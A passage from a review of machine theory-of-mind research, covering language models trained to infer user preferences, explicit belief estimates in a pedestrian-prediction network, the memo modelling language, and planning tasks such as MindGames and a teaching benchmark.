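| Hotels | Correct answers | 53% | 56% | 48% |
| Hotels | Bayesian guesses | 66% | 65% | 59% |
| Web shopping | None | 54% | 59% | 43% |
| Web shopping | Correct answers | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| Web shopping | Bayesian guesses | 73% | 70% | 69% |

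The models learned more from the Bayesian guesses than from the correct answers. A plausible reason is that nobody could know the correct answer in the first round, so a model trained on correct answers has to imitate choices that the conversation doesn't explain. The Bayesian guesses always follow from what the user has done so far, so the model can learn a consistent rule.

The transfer to shopping is more impressive than the transfer to hotels. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, while the shopping task uses descriptions of real products and has too many possible preferences for an exact Bayesian program to handle. But all three tasks reward a habit of choosing things that resemble the user's earlier choices. The results show that the models learned to adapt to a user, but they are weaker evidence that the models learned Bayesian reasoning.

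Qiu and colleagues also tested the assistants with 500 human participants as users. The trained models improved over the rounds and beat the Bayesian program, which did worse when people's choices didn't match their stated preferences. The untrained models did well after one round because many people want the same things, such as cheap flights, but these models didn't improve in later rounds. Models trained on Bayesian guesses outperformed their untrained versions in only some model families.

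This work also studies only attribution. The assistant infers what the user wants but doesn't try to change it, and it can't ask questions or choose which flights to compare. The scores before training are evidence that small models don't adapt to a user without help. The scores after training show only what such models can learn. Qiu and colleagues did not train larger models or ones that reason at length before answering.

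### Whether beliefs need to be explicit

Pan and Bergen (2025) ask whether explicit representations of belief are needed at all. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that they aren't needed for predicting choices. Their models have no component dedicated to storing probabilities about the user, yet after training they agreed with the Bayesian program about 80% of the time. Writing the preferences down was still useful, however. When the models were asked to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, a simple program using those ratings could generally make better recommendations than the models made directly.

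*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* tests explicit representations of desires and beliefs in a neural network that isn't a language model. The network takes as input the walks of simulated pedestrians, who each want certain kinds of place and may wrongly believe that some of them are closed. It estimates a pedestrian's desires from ten earlier walks, and his beliefs by comparing these with five recent ones. A pedestrian who has stopped visiting a café he used to visit often, for example, may think it has closed. The network then predicts a pedestrian's destination from the two estimates and his path so far.

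Removing the belief estimate changed the accuracy of these predictions by less than one percentage point. But with an explicit estimate, the researchers could ask what a pedestrian would do if he believed something else, by changing only that estimate and seeing how the predicted destination changed.

The edits worked much better for desires than for beliefs. Replacing a pedestrian's desires with those of someone who wanted another kind of place raised the predicted chance of his going to such a place by 14 to 34 percentage points, depending on how the researchers made the replacement. Editing his beliefs so that his actual destination was closed lowered the predicted chance of his going there by only about 2 points. In the simulation, a pedestrian never sets out for a place he believes is closed, so a correct causal model would have lowered the chance to zero. A network can evidently have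 a part labelled "belief" without treating it as a cause of behaviour. The edits also changed only the network's prediction, so the system infers mental states but does not plan to change them. At most, it could help a planner compare interventions, and its results are not evidence about unaided language models.

Explicit models are also limited because each new situation needs a new one, as Chandra and colleagues pointed out. Their programming language, memo, lets cognitive scientists write such models with any number of agents and levels of reasoning. Facts about the world, such as that people can't walk through walls, come from outside the language. The researchers also propose removing or changing some of memo's words to describe other theories of mind, such as that of a three-year-old who can't represent false beliefs. AutoToM, by comparison, selects from a short fixed list of variables.

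Memo is a formal proposal about what human theory of mind consists of, and writing a model in it doesn't involve a language model attributing mental states or intervening on them. A language model could perhaps write a memo program for each new situation and leave the inference to memo. That would fit Tenenbaum's (2026) broader argument in *Language Is Not All You Need* that language will get much further when combined with probabilistic programs and Bayesian models. But o3 won 65% of its Revealed games in MindGames without either, so a language model doesn't always need a separate model of the other agent to plan well.

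### From inference to planning

Researchers can also use an explicit model to evaluate how a language model behaves without one. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, a language model sees the route a learner took through a network of paths with rewards. It may then reveal one path to the learner, and should pick one that would lead to a better route. The task tests planning because the language model has to choose what to disclose. The researchers compare its choices with those of several simple programs. One is an ideal Bayesian teacher that infers which paths the learner doesn't know about, and others follow rules of thumb such as pointing to a large reward. A language model that reasons about the learner's knowledge should resemble the Bayesian teacher most, especially when the largest reward is on a path the learner already knows.

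MindGames would suit a system that combines the two approaches. The target has one of three values for each of three attributes, and either knows or doesn't know each of nine facts, which makes 3³ × 2⁹ = 13,824 possible states of mind. A program could check them all and calculate which question or disclosure to try next. If the program also used the target's actual decision rule, we would learn almost nothing from its success about the language model that turned its choices into sentences.

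A more informative test would have o3 predict what the target would choose in each state, as GPT-4o did for the diners in LAIP, and let the program search for the best move using those predictions. If this combination won most Hidden games, o3's predictions would be good enough to win, so its own failures there would have to come from how it searches or from not noticing that it should ask.
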